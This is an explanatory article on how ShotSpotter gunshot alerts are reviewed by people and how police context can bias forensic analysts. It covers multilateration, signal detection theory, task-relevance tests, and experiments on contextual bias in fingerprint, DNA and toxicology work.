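# Contextual bias when human analysts review machine-flagged gunshot sounds

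## How a recorded bang becomes a gunshot report

Acoustic gunshot detection uses networked outdoor microphones to distinguish gunfire from other city noise, locate it and alert the police. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, run by the American company SoundThinking, which was itself called ShotSpotter, Inc. until 2023. According to SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), ShotSpotter contracts covered 178 cities and 22 universities and corporations at the end of 2025. Police send patrols in response to its alerts, and prosecutors use its records at trial. SoundThinking stated on its product page in late 2026 that its evidence and testimony had been admitted in more than 500 court cases.

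Two kinds of employee may review a recorded sound before it is used in court. A real-time reviewer listens to a sound flagged by software and decides within about a minute whether to alert police. A forensic analyst may return to the same recording days or weeks later, usually at the request of police or prosecutors, and may write a report or testify. Both rely on their hearing and sight, so both are open in principle to contextual bias, in which information about the case that is not in the evidence itself influences an examiner's judgement. The scope for this bias depends on what each of them knows when making the decision, which in turn depends on the order of events.

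### From microphone to map

The sensors sit on light posts and utility poles, typically 15 to 25 per square mile. Each one filters out traffic and wind and reacts to impulsive sounds, which start abruptly and fade quickly. It measures features of the pulse such as sharpness, strength, duration and rise time, and sends them to SoundThinking's servers with its position and the sound's exact time and angle of arrival. The servers process the sound further only if three or more sensors picked up the same impulse. SoundThinking reports that an average of six to eight sensors pick up a gunshot.

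The software locates a sound before classifying it. It uses multilateration, which calculates location from differences in arrival time at different microphones. Brendan Max, who heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, Illinois, gives the simplest case in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), where a sound reaches one microphone a second before it reaches another. Sound travels about 340 metres in a second, so the source is about 340 metres closer to the first microphone. In general, *d*₂ − *d*₁ = *c* × Δ*t*, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances from the source to the first and second microphones, *c* is the speed of sound and Δ*t* is the delay.

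A one-second difference in arrival time between two microphones fits many possible positions. If the microphones are 500 metres apart, the gun could have been 100 metres from the first and 440 from the second, or 300 and 640. All the points with the same difference in distance form a curve called a hyperbola. A third microphone creates more pairs, each with its own curve, and the software places the shot where the curves cross. With more than three microphones, the curves seldom meet at a single point, so the software looks for the position with the least error.

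The calculation assumes that the sound took a straight path to each sensor. In a city, sound often goes around buildings or bounces off them, which Max regards as a serious source of error. An echo that arrives 73 milliseconds later than the direct sound would have adds about 25 metres to the apparent path. That is also the radius within which SoundThinking guarantees to place 90% of detectable outdoor incidents, according to its *Detailed Forensic Report* (2023), a sample of the document it prepares for court. A person or program has to choose which pulse on each recording counts as the direct arrival.

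The software then converts the coordinates into a street address by looking them up in a city's land records or a commercial map. The coordinates and the address can therefore change separately, which matters in the Chicago prosecution of Michael Williams.

A classifier, a program that sorts sounds by their features, then compares the pulse with patterns from earlier gunfire and other street noise. It discards sounds it classes as obviously not gunfire, and no person hears them. Everything else goes to a reviewer. The reviewers' decisions go back into the database from which the classifier learns. This is a sensible way to improve the software, but it makes the classifier and the reviewers less independent than the sequence suggests. If reviewers tend to mistake one kind of firework for a pistol, the classifier can learn the same mistake, and its output will then appear to confirm the next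 reviewer's error.

### The reviewer's minute

SoundThinking installed its first sensors in Redwood City, California, in 1996 but had no reviewers of its own until 2011, leaving 911 dispatchers and police to judge each potential gunshot (Associated Press, *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*, January 2023). The company's history describes the change as an improvement in training, tools and performance measurement. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about the system, gave a blunter reason at a 2013 hearing, saying the software was known to produce false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen."

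Reviewers now work around the clock from centres in Fremont, California, and Washington, D.C. They play the clips and look at a picture of the sound wave. According to *ShotSpotter* (2026), the New York Police Department's policy on the system, each clip in New York runs from one second before the bang to one second after it. The reviewer therefore hears very little of the street around the sound. A reviewer who confirms gunfire can add tags for several shooters, a fully automatic or high-capacity weapon, or a vehicle. SoundThinking says the usual time from gunfire to alert is about 45 seconds. In New York the alert goes first to the department's operations staff, who pass it to the communications section, and a dispatcher then assigns a patrol.

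The fullest public account of how reviewers decide is a confidential 19-page operations document from 2021, written by David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the review centres. The company argued in court for more than a year that the document was a trade secret, and the Associated Press obtained it around the time a Chicago court lifted a protective order. The Cook County public defender's office had issued several subpoenas for guidelines, manuals or scientific protocols, and received only this document. The company acknowledged having other training and operational materials, which it also treats as secret.

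Valdez lists several signs of gunfire. One is a waveform that looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", presumably because a muzzle blast begins with a tall spike and tapers off. Another is cadence, the rhythm of successive bangs. The list also includes "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind." Compelling enough audio may override everything else. As the Associated Press describes them, these criteria call for judgement rather than measurement, so two conscientious reviewers could disagree about the same clip. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics at Montana State University who read the document for the agency, said that some recordings are obvious while others are just a series of pings, and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

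A section of the document is titled "Adopting a New York State of Mind". The New York police had asked the company to stop posting alerts as "probable gunfire" and to send only definite labels, gunfire or not gunfire. Valdez presents this as training in decisiveness. Earlier labels were less definite. Max notes that in a 2017 San Francisco trial, Greene described a reviewer who listened to the audio, looked at the waveform and made a judgement call to change "possible gunshots" to "multiple gunshots".

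Dropping the middle category has a cost whichever way the close calls go. A detective or prosecutor who reads the alert later cannot tell an unmistakable burst from a coin toss, because the doubt never entered the record. The direction of the effect is harder to call. Experts whom the Associated Press consulted thought that such guidance, under time pressure, could push reviewers towards calling a doubtful sound a gunshot. Yet a reviewer who took the demand for complete certainty literally would dismiss every doubtful sound, which pushes the other way. The company's position was that human review is a positive check on the algorithm and that the document reflects the high standard of accuracy its reviewers must meet. The wording of a manual cannot settle this; it would take a test on sounds whose source is known. (The hedge has survived in police paperwork, incidentally. The NYPD policy of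 February 2026 still speaks of "possible gunfire" when it describes what reviewers pass on.)

Until June 2022, reviewers could also consider whether the algorithm had rated a sound as gunfire with high confidence. The company then stopped showing them the rating, saying that other elements were better guides to an accurate assessment. This removed one obvious prompt for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is also a small instance of blinding, which means keeping information from an examiner until they have recorded the judgement it could influence. The protection is only partial, because reviewers still know that the sound passed the filter, and they may still see the machine's label, since the company's statement was about the confidence rating. Reviewers do disagree with the software, about one time in ten according to the company's 2021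 figure.

Greene testified in 2013 that the company liked to hire former soldiers and police officers as reviewers because they know firearms, and musicians because they tend to have a better ear. Training included hundreds of audio samples and visits to rifle ranges. The job adverts Max found from 2021 and 2023 were less specialised and asked for a year of professional experience, preferably in a call centre. He also cites testimony from 2017 that new reviewers received two to six weeks of mentoring on the job, whereas fingerprint examiners train for one to two years. Max's office defends people charged on this evidence, and he chooses comparisons that suit the defence, but the adverts and testimony came from the company.

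SoundThinking rejects the criticism on an undated FAQ page, where it describes a two-month certification course that requires each reviewer to detect gunfire with 99% accuracy. Training may have grown longer since 2017. The 99% figure is hard to interpret because the company does not describe the test there. A trainee could reach it on clean recordings and still struggle with Maher's pings. An undated SoundThinking advert for a review-centre manager mentions a "ShotSpotter Academy" for new hires, continuous performance metrics and a "service-first" culture in which staff act urgently for police agencies when a case involves a mass shooting or an officer.

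### After the alert

SoundThinking's *Using ShotSpotter for Officer-Involved Shooting Cases* explains that officers at the scene can report victims, shell casings or property damage back to the company through a feature of the ShotSpotter app named "Ground Truth". Researchers use the term more strictly, to mean knowledge of a sound's source obtained independently of the system and its reviewers. A fresh casing on the pavement comes close to meeting that definition, but an officer's firm belief that there must have been a shot does not.

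The first document that investigators can use is the Investigative Lead Summary, a short record of the time, approximate location and audio. It is machine-generated, as SoundThinking's *Forensic Services* (2025), a leaflet for police and lawyers, notes. But according to the annual report, it gives the details of an incident as review-centre staff reported them, so a person chose the word "gunfire" that appears in it.

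In *How ShotSpotter Forensic Services Supports Your Agency in High-Profile Shooting Investigations*, guidance current in 2026, SoundThinking advises police who believe a reviewer dismissed a real shot to report the possible misclassification, "provide ground truth" and request a reassessment. Whoever reassesses the sound therefore knows from the request which answer the police expect. If the reassessment changes the label, a full forensic report can follow.

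A different procedure applies when too few sensors pick up a shot for the system to create an incident. Police have 24 hours to request a search before the sensors overwrite their audio (the annual report gives 30 hours). Company staff then search individual sensors for sounds consistent with gunfire, within parameters that the police supply. The NYPD policy allows this only when someone presents evidence that the system missed a gunshot. This condition protects privacy by keeping staff from searching through a full day of street sound, but it also means that the person listening has already been told there is a gunshot to find.

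The Detailed Forensic Report is the most consequential stage. SoundThinking (2024) told New York City's comptroller that by July 2024 it had prepared 586 of these reports for use in the state's courts, at the request of New York police or prosecutors. According to the company's *Detailed Forensic Report Request Form*, police pay nothing for a report they need for a search warrant or after a police shooting. Lawyers who want an expert witness apply separately using the *Expert Witness Services Request Form*, in which SoundThinking sets a fee of $350 an hour for testimony and promises any necessary report within ten business days of approval.

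The sample report covers an invented incident with nine shots in 3.3 seconds, and gives each shot a time to the millisecond and its own coordinates. The analyst obtains these by "post-processing", which SoundThinking describes as a manual re-evaluation with software that duplicates the real-time location algorithms. The formulas stay the same, but the analyst can choose which parts of the raw data to feed into them to separate noises from different sources. In the sample, five sensors took part in the automatic detection and the analyst used clips from four. An analyst may have good reasons to leave a sensor out, but that choice can affect the result. Analysts can also often access more audio than the system captured automatically, and find additional rounds in it. A change of this kind in the number of shots is central to a case from Rochester, New York.

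Some findings go beyond counting shots. In a webinar that SoundThinking summarised in 2026 as *Beyond the Gunshot*, Melissa Dooher, a former prosecutor who manages the company's forensic team, described reports that address who fired first, whether there was more than one gun, and whether a pause suggests reloading. She said that the analysis of who fired first works best when the shooters stood well apart. She also described a case in which more than a dozen sensors registered the earlier shots but only a few registered the last one. This supported the prosecutor's theory of an execution, with the final shot fired towards the ground. The theory may have been right, but the sample report lists other things that can weaken a shot's sound, including an obstructed muzzle and a small calibre, and a low sensor count does not by itself favour an execution over these.

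Before the work starts, the company asks police for the address, precise times, case number and lead investigator's contact details. It also asks for "scene context", such as whether anyone fired indoors, inside a vehicle or near a reflecting surface. An analyst may well need some of this, because an echo from a wall can be mistaken for another shot. But police can also include their theory of the case in the same message.

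The table lists each point at which a person at the company makes a decision. The last column shows whether a police account could have reached that person, not whether it did.

| Decision | What the person hears and sees | Time | What the person may change | Police account by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time review of a flagged sound (company staff since 2011) | Short clips and a picture of the waveform; until June 2022 also the algorithm's confidence | Under a minute (2021 to 2026) | The label; tags for several shooters, automatic fire or a vehicle | Ordinarily no, since the alert is what sends officers |
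| Reassessment of a dismissed sound (guidance current in 2026) | The stored audio and data, with whatever police offer as "ground truth" | No limit in the guidance | The label, from non-gunfire to gunfire | Yes, police start the process |
| Search for a shot that raised no alert (policy and guidance current in 2026) | Audio from individual sensors, within parameters police supply | Police must ask within 24 hours | Whether there is any record of a gunshot | Yes, it directs the search |
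| Detailed Forensic Report (practice from 2023 to 2026) | All available clips and waveforms, with police notes on the scene | Two to three weeks; 24 to 48 hours after a police shooting | The number, timing and position of shots; findings on weapons and movement | Yes, police or lawyers usually make the request |

People who have more time to judge a sound are also more likely to know what police think about it. The reviewer has seconds and normally knows nothing of the police's views. The analyst has weeks and the widest freedom to revise, but works at a stage when investigators may already have a suspect and a shot count in mind. The sample report ends by advising readers to corroborate its conclusions with recovered casings and witness statements. This advice is sound as long as the analyst did not know about the casings and statements while counting the shots.

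## What contextual bias is and which information an analyst needs

The current American definition of contextual bias comes from OSAC, which coordinates forensic science standards in the United States. A 2025 standards document defines it as a tendency for case-specific information to affect the impartial "collection, perception, or interpretation of evidence". An analyst who knows what police think is therefore biased only if that knowledge affects the work. A police account could affect how many sensors an analyst pulls audio from (collection), whether a faint thump in that audio sounds like a shot (perception), and whether the analyst records it as a shot or an echo (interpretation).

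An earlier definition from OSAC (2020) covered only information that is irrelevant to the task or inappropriate to consider. The newer wording is better because information that an analyst needs can also mislead. Under both definitions, a biased conclusion can still be correct. For example, an analyst who hears a fifth shot because police expect five is biased, even though five shots may well have been fired.

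The UK's Forensic Science Regulator lists several related biases. In expectation bias, what people expect to find affects what they do find. In confirmation bias, they look for evidence that supports a hypothesis and neglect evidence that might conflict with it. In anchoring, they rely too heavily on an initial piece of information. The word "contextual" describes where information came from rather than what the mind does with it, so a police shot count could trigger all three of these biases at once.

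### How it differs from lying, poor skill and other pressures

With contextual bias, an analyst's answer changes with what they have been told about the incident, so they can label the same clip a gunshot after one phone call and a firework after another. Unlike someone who fabricates a result knowing it to be false, a biased analyst believes their own report and can repeat it under oath in good faith. Incompetence also produces honest errors, but a listener with a poor ear who mistakes a firecracker for a pistol will do so whatever police have said.

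Financial pressure is separate from contextual bias. SoundThinking sells to police forces, and its employees might want to please them, but an analyst could not work out from that interest alone whether the police would prefer four shots or five. The analyst would learn the number from the police account, as would a university acoustician with no stake in the contract.

Automation bias comes from a machine's output. In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues cite an example from fingerprint work, where examiners made more false matches with prints near the top of a database's list of candidates. A real-time reviewer is mainly open to automation bias, because they normally have no police account. A forensic analyst can be influenced by both the software and the police, and the two can conflict. When police ask for a second look at a sound that the software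 called a firework, trust in the software favours keeping that label, while trust in the police favours changing it.

Contextual bias can affect honest analysts. In *Cognitive bias in forensic science*, an interview published by the expert-witness training firm Bond Solon, the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror describes the bias as unintentional and outside a person's awareness or control. He studies hard-working, honest experts who still get things wrong. Many practitioners have seen it differently. In *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, Thompson (2011) recalls asking forensic scientists why they did not keep case information from the people doing the tests. A common answer was that people of integrity did not need such precautions, and some said they found the question insulting.

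William Thompson, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, says that people cannot observe how they make their own judgements. He describes a consumer study in which researchers laid out four pairs of socks and asked people to rate them. People tended to prefer whichever pair lay furthest to the right. When asked whether position had mattered, they denied it and praised the socks. Psychologists call this misplaced faith in one's own account the introspection illusion. Because of it, an analyst's sincere answer to "Did the detective's call influence you?" is poor evidence either way. The illusion also makes ethics training a weak remedy. Wang, in *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Science*, argues that treating the bias as misconduct stigmatises examiners without solving the problem.

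### The test of task relevance

The usual test for what an analyst should know comes from *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a 2015 statement of views by the US National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body. The commission wanted forensic scientists to rely only on task-relevant information in their analyses. Thompson (2023) expresses the commission's test in symbols in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, and these are easy to apply to sound.

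Let *E* be the recording, *H* the hypothesis that a gun made the sound, and *A* the rival hypothesis that something else did. Then *p*(*E* | *H*) is the probability of getting such a recording if a gun made the sound. A piece of context, *C*, is task-relevant if

*p*(*E* | *H*, *C*) ≠ *p*(*E* | *H*) or *p*(*E* | *A*, *C*) ≠ *p*(*E* | *A*).

The analyst first supposes that a gun made the sound and asks whether the new fact changes what the recording should be like. The analyst then supposes that something else made the sound and asks the same question. If the answer is no both times, the fact is task-irrelevant.

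A fact can be true and useful and still fail this test. Suppose a neighbour says she saw a man fire a pistol. Her statement makes a gunshot much more likely, but a pistol makes the same noise whether or not anyone is watching. The difference shows up in Bayes' rule, which gives the odds on a hypothesis after new evidence:

odds after the recording = likelihood ratio × odds before the recording.

The likelihood ratio is *p*(*E* | *H*) / *p*(*E* | *A*), or how many times more probable the recording is if a gun made the sound than if something else did. If the ratio is 5 and the odds of a gunshot are even beforehand, they become 5 to 1. If the neighbour's statement has already raised the odds to 9 to 1, they become 45 to 1. The recording contributes a factor of 5 in both cases, and the analyst's job is to supply that factor.

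Laboratories have not always kept to this. Thompson quotes a California DNA analyst's notes about Miller, the prosecutor: "Miller wants to connect this guy to scene w/DNA". The note may have been accurate, but what the prosecutor wanted was irrelevant to interpreting the DNA.

The National Commission on Forensic Science rejected a commenter's request to limit its document to disciplines that trace evidence to a particular source. It explained that context can also bias classification, citing a study of experts assessing skeletal remains. Deciding whether a sound is a gunshot or a firework is a classification task. The commission also saw no reason for a technical reviewer, who checks a colleague's work, to have task-irrelevant information.

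The relevance principle is now widely regarded as the gold standard in forensic science, according to Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, though not all examiners follow it. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) asked analysts from several disciplines what information they considered relevant. Between 6% and 10% would review a suspect's criminal history, and roughly 20% to 30% would review a confession. Curley and colleagues cite these figures in their *Reply* to Thompson as a sign that the line between relevant and irrelevant information is less clear than it looks. Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, calls the principle's definition of relevance a "bright-line standard". The survey does not settle whether the rule is clear, because analysts can give different answers by not applying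 a clear rule, so harder examples are a better guide.

### Applying the test to a recorded bang

The commission left each discipline to define what is relevant to its own work. For gunshot audio, its test gives the following answers.

| Information | Does the analyst need it? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Time and address to search | Yes, to find the audio | At the start, as a broad window |
| "An officer was involved" | No | Never; a manager may need it for scheduling |
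| "Listen for additional shots" | The instruction to count, without "additional" | At the start, in neutral words |
| Number of shots police believe were fired | Not for counting | After the analyst's own count, if a court wants rival counts compared |
| Calibre | Sometimes, to interpret the pulses | After a first count |
| Where casings were found | No | After the location is final, for comparison |
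| A suspect's car on camera | No | Never |
| A failed sensor | Yes | At the start |
| Air temperature | Yes, for the location | At the start |
| A fireworks holiday | Depends on the rival hypothesis | After a first description of the sound |

Air temperature is the easiest case, because an analyst needs it to locate the shot and knowing it doesn't reveal the police theory. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a one-second delay between two microphones means a difference in distance of about 331 metres at 0°C and about 349 metres at 30°C. An analyst who used the wrong figure would put the shot in the wrong place.

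A failed sensor is almost as simple. If the nearest microphone was dead, its silence isn't evidence against a shot. Gebharter and Sikorski point out a problem with such facts, using the example of a contaminated DNA sample. The expert should allow for the contamination, but a jury that hears about it separately may discount the result a second time. A gunshot report could reduce that risk by naming the failed sensor and explaining how the analyst allowed for it.

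It is harder to decide whether an analyst should know the time and address. Someone needs them to find the right recording, and the commission accepted that information needed to choose an examination is relevant, at least at first. But an exact time and address also let the analyst predict where in the recording a shot should appear. The sound of a shot at a stated corner would reach a sensor 500 metres away about 1.5 seconds later, and an analyst who knows this may accept any bump in the signal at that point as the shot. A half-hour window and an area of a few blocks would reveal less, but someone would have to listen to more audio.

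"Listen for additional shots" tells the analyst to count shots, which is necessary, but "additional" also implies that the existing count is too low. Asking the analyst to mark every impulsive sound in a given minute, and to say what probably made each one, gives the instruction without the hint. The police count fails the test for the same reason as the neighbour's statement. Whether a pulse is a shot or an echo depends on its source, and a detective's belief that there were five shots doesn't change the pulse's shape or timing. The count becomes relevant later if a court wants to know whether the recording fits five shots better than four. The analyst should then have both numbers, as competing hypotheses.

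Calibre is task-relevant but can still bias the analyst. Many rifle bullets travel faster than sound, so a microphone near the bullet's path can pick up a sharp crack before the muzzle blast. An analyst who did not know about the rifle might count one shot as two. But the calibre also suggests that police have found a gun or a casing, and therefore that somebody probably fired. In *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, Kaye (2015) noted that the commission took no position on facts that are both relevant and biasing. He suggested withholding such a fact if it adds little to the analysis and could distort it a great deal. A less drastic option for calibre is to have the analyst count first, then learn the calibre and record any change with the reason for it.

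Although casings may have flown or been kicked some distance, they are good evidence of where a gun was fired. For that reason, the analyst should calculate the location without them, so that a match between the two positions gives investigators independent confirmation. Footage of a suspect's car may be strong evidence of who was there, but it doesn't change the sound of a gun fired in the street. Whether someone fired inside a car is relevant, because the bodywork can muffle the blast, but the analyst can consider that possibility without knowing whose car it was.

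An officer's involvement doesn't change how a gunshot sounds either. It does affect the deadline, so whoever schedules the work has to know. The commission's answer to a similar question about priorities was to have a case manager talk to the police, or to shield the analyst in some other way. Without such a safeguard, the analyst learns how much is at stake and for whom.

The fireworks holiday is the most awkward example. If the rival hypothesis is "a firework made this sound", the date is irrelevant on a quiet recording, because a firework sounds the same on 4 July as on 4 March. If the rival is "something other than a gun", the date matters. On 4 July, non-gun sounds are much more often fireworks and less often slammed doors, and fireworks sound more like guns. A gun-like recording is therefore weaker evidence of a gun on that date, because it is more likely to occur without one. Curley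 and colleagues object in their *Reply* that the probability of the evidence under "not the suspect" is hard to estimate. They have a point here, because the less specific the rival hypothesis is, the less clear it is which information is relevant.

### Moving the threshold without hearing any better

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out signals from noise, shows how task-irrelevant information can affect a decision. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) applies the theory to examiners who compare patterns such as fingerprints. It also applies to analysts who listen to possible gunshots.

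Suppose each bang leaves the listener with an impression of how gun-like it was, which can be placed on a scale. Sounds from other sources average 0 on this scale and gunshots average *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Both kinds vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the curves overlap. The listener reports a gunshot whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, *t*. The listener's sensitivity is *d*′, the distance between the two averages, and it does not depend on where the threshold lies. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

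hit rate = Φ(*d*′ − *t*) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−*t*).

A listener with *d*′ = 2 and a threshold of 1.0 correctly reports 84% of gunshots and wrongly reports 16% of other sounds as gunshots. If a detective mentions that a man has been shot, and this makes the listener readier to say "gunshot" so that the threshold falls to 0.5, hits rise to 93% and false alarms to 31%. The listener catches more gunshots without hearing any better, since *d*′ is still 2. With better hearing, at *d*′ = 3 and a threshold of 1.5, the listener would also catch 93% of gunshots, but with only 7% false alarms.

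The shift also makes a report of "gunshot" weaker evidence. The report's likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, falls from 5.3 to 3.0. Thompson fitted a similar model to data from a large test of fingerprint examiners. At the threshold those examiners used, a reported match had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by less than a quarter of a standard deviation roughly halved that ratio, and lowering it by about one standard deviation reduced the ratio to 39. A small increase in willingness to say yes can therefore make a report much weaker evidence, especially where false alarms were rare to begin with.

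Expectation might instead change what the listener hears. Psychologists distinguish sensation, in which the senses first register a stimulus, from perception, in which the mind gives it meaning. Wang explains that experience and expectation affect perception. If the detective's remark made every bang seem half a unit more gun-like, a listener who kept the threshold at 1.0 would again have 93% hits and 31% false alarms. The two rates alone are therefore not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

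The remedy depends on whether context has lowered the listener's threshold for reporting a gunshot or changed what the listener hears. A graded answer would preserve the doubt of a listener who has only lowered the threshold and may still be able to say that the sound was doubtful, but a listener whose perception has changed will sincerely describe a clear shot. Thompson makes a similar point that examiners who report the strength of evidence instead of a yes or no have no threshold to move, but context could still affect their estimates.

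### The case for letting analysts use context

Lowering the threshold can make an analyst right more often. Take 100 sounds that police have asked about, and suppose that 90 really were gunshots, because police seldom ask without a reason. With the threshold at 1.0, the listener labels about 84 of them correctly. At 0.5 the figure is about 91. (If only 10 of the 100 were gunshots, the same change would cut the correct labels from 84 to about 72.)

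Curley and colleagues make this argument for forensic science in general. They cite the view that true matches outnumber non-matches in casework, so a bias towards the prosecution may produce more correct answers. They also cite work that treats an examiner's use of prior beliefs as rational, since it resembles Bayesian updating. Their *Reply* adds that ignoring base rates is itself a recognised cognitive bias, and that context can serve as a "sanity check" that leads an examiner to recheck an implausible result. They do not recommend that examiners start using task-irrelevant information, and ask for better experiments first.

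Thompson concedes part of this. He modelled a simplified court that convicts on evidence from an eyewitness and a forensic examiner, and scored a false conviction as ten times worse than a false acquittal. The court scored best with the examiner's lowest threshold when 90% of suspects were guilty, and with the highest when 10% were. In both settings, though, an innocent suspect's risk of conviction rose from 0.6% to 8.1% as the examiner went from the highest threshold to the lowest.

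The main reply is that combining evidence is the court's task. A court already has the detective's reasons for believing there was a shot, and wants to know what the recording adds. If those reasons put the odds at 9 to 1, a "gunshot" report from the listener with the higher threshold raises them to about 48 to 1. The same report at the lower threshold raises them to only 27 to 1. A court that did not know the threshold had moved would give the report too much weight, as well as counting the detective's reasons twice. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox: analysts who use context to get the right answer can make the court more likely to get the wrong one. (A report of "not a gunshot" becomes more informative at the lower threshold, but prosecutors rarely need one.)

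Analysts are also badly placed to combine the evidence because they usually know only what police and prosecutors have told them, which may be incomplete or slanted. Kaye adds that a jury cannot weigh an expert's opinion properly without knowing which part of it is science. He sees the same difficulty in research on accuracy, such as a study that compared microscopic hair examinations with DNA results. The examiners had not been shielded from other information, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from examining the hair.

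Despite these objections, the sanity check is defensible if the analyst has already recorded a result and the record shows what changed. The argument from base rates also holds for people whose job is to make a decision on all the evidence. Thompson gives the example of a medical examiner, who has a legal duty to determine the cause of death and may properly consider a suicide note. A real-time reviewer deciding whether to send a patrol is in a similar position, and could reasonably take a fireworks holiday into account. But if the reviewer's label goes into a case file, a lawyer may mistake it for a finding based on the sound alone.

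## What happens when forensic experts are told about the case

Researchers usually test for contextual bias by giving examiners the same evidence with different information about the case and checking whether their judgements change. Cooper and Meterko's systematic review, quoted in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that demonstrated an influence of confirmation bias. That count doesn't measure how large the influence was, and some of the best-known experiments are weaker than their reputation suggests.

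### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

Dror first proposed testing whether fingerprint examiners would stand by their earlier matches if they saw the same prints with a different account of the case. David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that they would and urged him not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*. They ran the test anyway, and *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reported the result.

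The five examiners who took part had an average of 17 years' experience. They had agreed to be tested without warning within the following 12 months. For each examiner, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints, one from a crime scene and one from a suspect, that that examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

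A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair of prints and falsely said they were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings, an error that led to the arrest of an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield. The examiners had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now called the prints a definite non-match, a fourth said there was too little information to decide, and only one repeated the original answer.

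Four of the five examiners changed their minds, which is a high proportion but comes from a tiny sample. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common the effect is. Dror and colleagues anticipated this objection. They wrote that even if ten times as many examiners had taken part and no more had changed their minds, roughly 10% would have proved susceptible (four out of 50 is 8%), and that this would be serious enough in criminal justice.

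The study's conclusion depends on the story having caused all four changes. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves for no obvious reason, and the study had no comparison group that re-examined old prints without a story. Still, ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain three outright reversals in five decisions, since two outsiders had confirmed every match.

The story was also about as strong as possible, because it gave the examiners the answer. Another early experiment, closer to ordinary casework, led fingerprint examiners to believe that the suspect either had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their own earlier judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. That figure is far below 80% and is probably a better guide to the effect of a detective's passing remark.

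### One DNA mixture, seventeen analysts

A DNA mixture contains genetic material from several people, and an analyst has to decide whether a particular suspect could be one of them. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used a mixture from a real gang-rape prosecution. One of the attackers had agreed to testify against other men in return for a lighter sentence. State law barred his testimony without corroboration, so the prosecution depended on the DNA. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of the men he named.

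The researchers gave the same charts to 17 other analysts, all doing casework at one accredited government laboratory in North America. They received the technical details, such as the concentration of DNA in the sample, but no information about the plea bargain. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion.

The experiment is good evidence that interpreting a mixture can be subjective, because all 17 analysts worked under the same guidelines and still gave three different answers. It is much weaker evidence of contextual bias, because no group of analysts saw the charts after being told about the case. The only result from people who knew about the case is the original one. That result could have differed for other reasons, and the researchers chose which case to use. A single analyst with the same habits as the 17 would have reached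 the original conclusion about 6% of the time without knowing anything about the case.

Dror and Hampikian wrote that context "appears to have influenced" the interpretation, and that firm conclusions are always hard to draw from real casework. Later summaries tend to omit this caution. For instance, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes the study as one in which analysts formed different opinions if they knew about the plea bargain.

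Their paper also describes an exercise in which John Butler of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent identical mixture data to volunteer laboratories. For the same profile, the laboratories' statistics ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 quadrillion, a factor of nearly three billion. Since the laboratories disagreed this much without details of the case to sway them, one unusual answer is weak evidence of bias. But a method that allows such a wide range of answers also leaves plenty of room for those details to influence an analyst's conclusion.

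### A test with a fixed cut-off

Toxicology should be harder to bias, since much of it depends on numbers. Hamnett and Dror (2020), in *The effect of contextual information on decision-making in forensic toxicology*, asked 58 third-year forensic science and forensic chemistry students to interpret opiate screening results from five deaths. A reading below 0.63 meant the sample needed a second, confirmatory test, and a reading above 0.63 meant it was negative. Of the students, 32 saw only the readings, and 26 also saw a sentence about each case.

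One reading, 0.67, was just on the negative side of the cutoff. It came with a sentence about a known intravenous drug user whose body lay near a syringe of brown liquid. Adding that sentence raised the share of students who wrongly sent the sample for confirmation from 9% to 30%, and lowered the share who were unsure from 21% to 11%. The description made some students more certain, although the evidence was no clearer.

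In a second case the reading was clearly negative, but the dead person was a baby who had been receiving palliative care that included morphine, and whose parents were suing the health service. Errors rose from two students in 32 to five in 26. The paper reports no significance tests, so it is worth checking how easily chance could produce these differences. If the story had no effect, at least five of the seven errors in the baby's case would still fall in the smaller group about 14% of the time. For the drug user the figure is about 4%, which is more persuasive, though this was the largest difference among five cases. (The paper's counts for that case add up to one more student in each group than its stated totals.)

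The students who read the stories also made more mistakes when the story supported the right answer. One story said that the dead person had been prescribed morphine after surgery, and the reading was clearly positive. Contextual bias should have reduced errors here, but they rose from 6% to 15%. Hamnett and Dror suggest that the extra reading may have made the task more mentally demanding. If so, distraction caused some of the overall fall in accuracy, which makes that fall a poor measure of bias.

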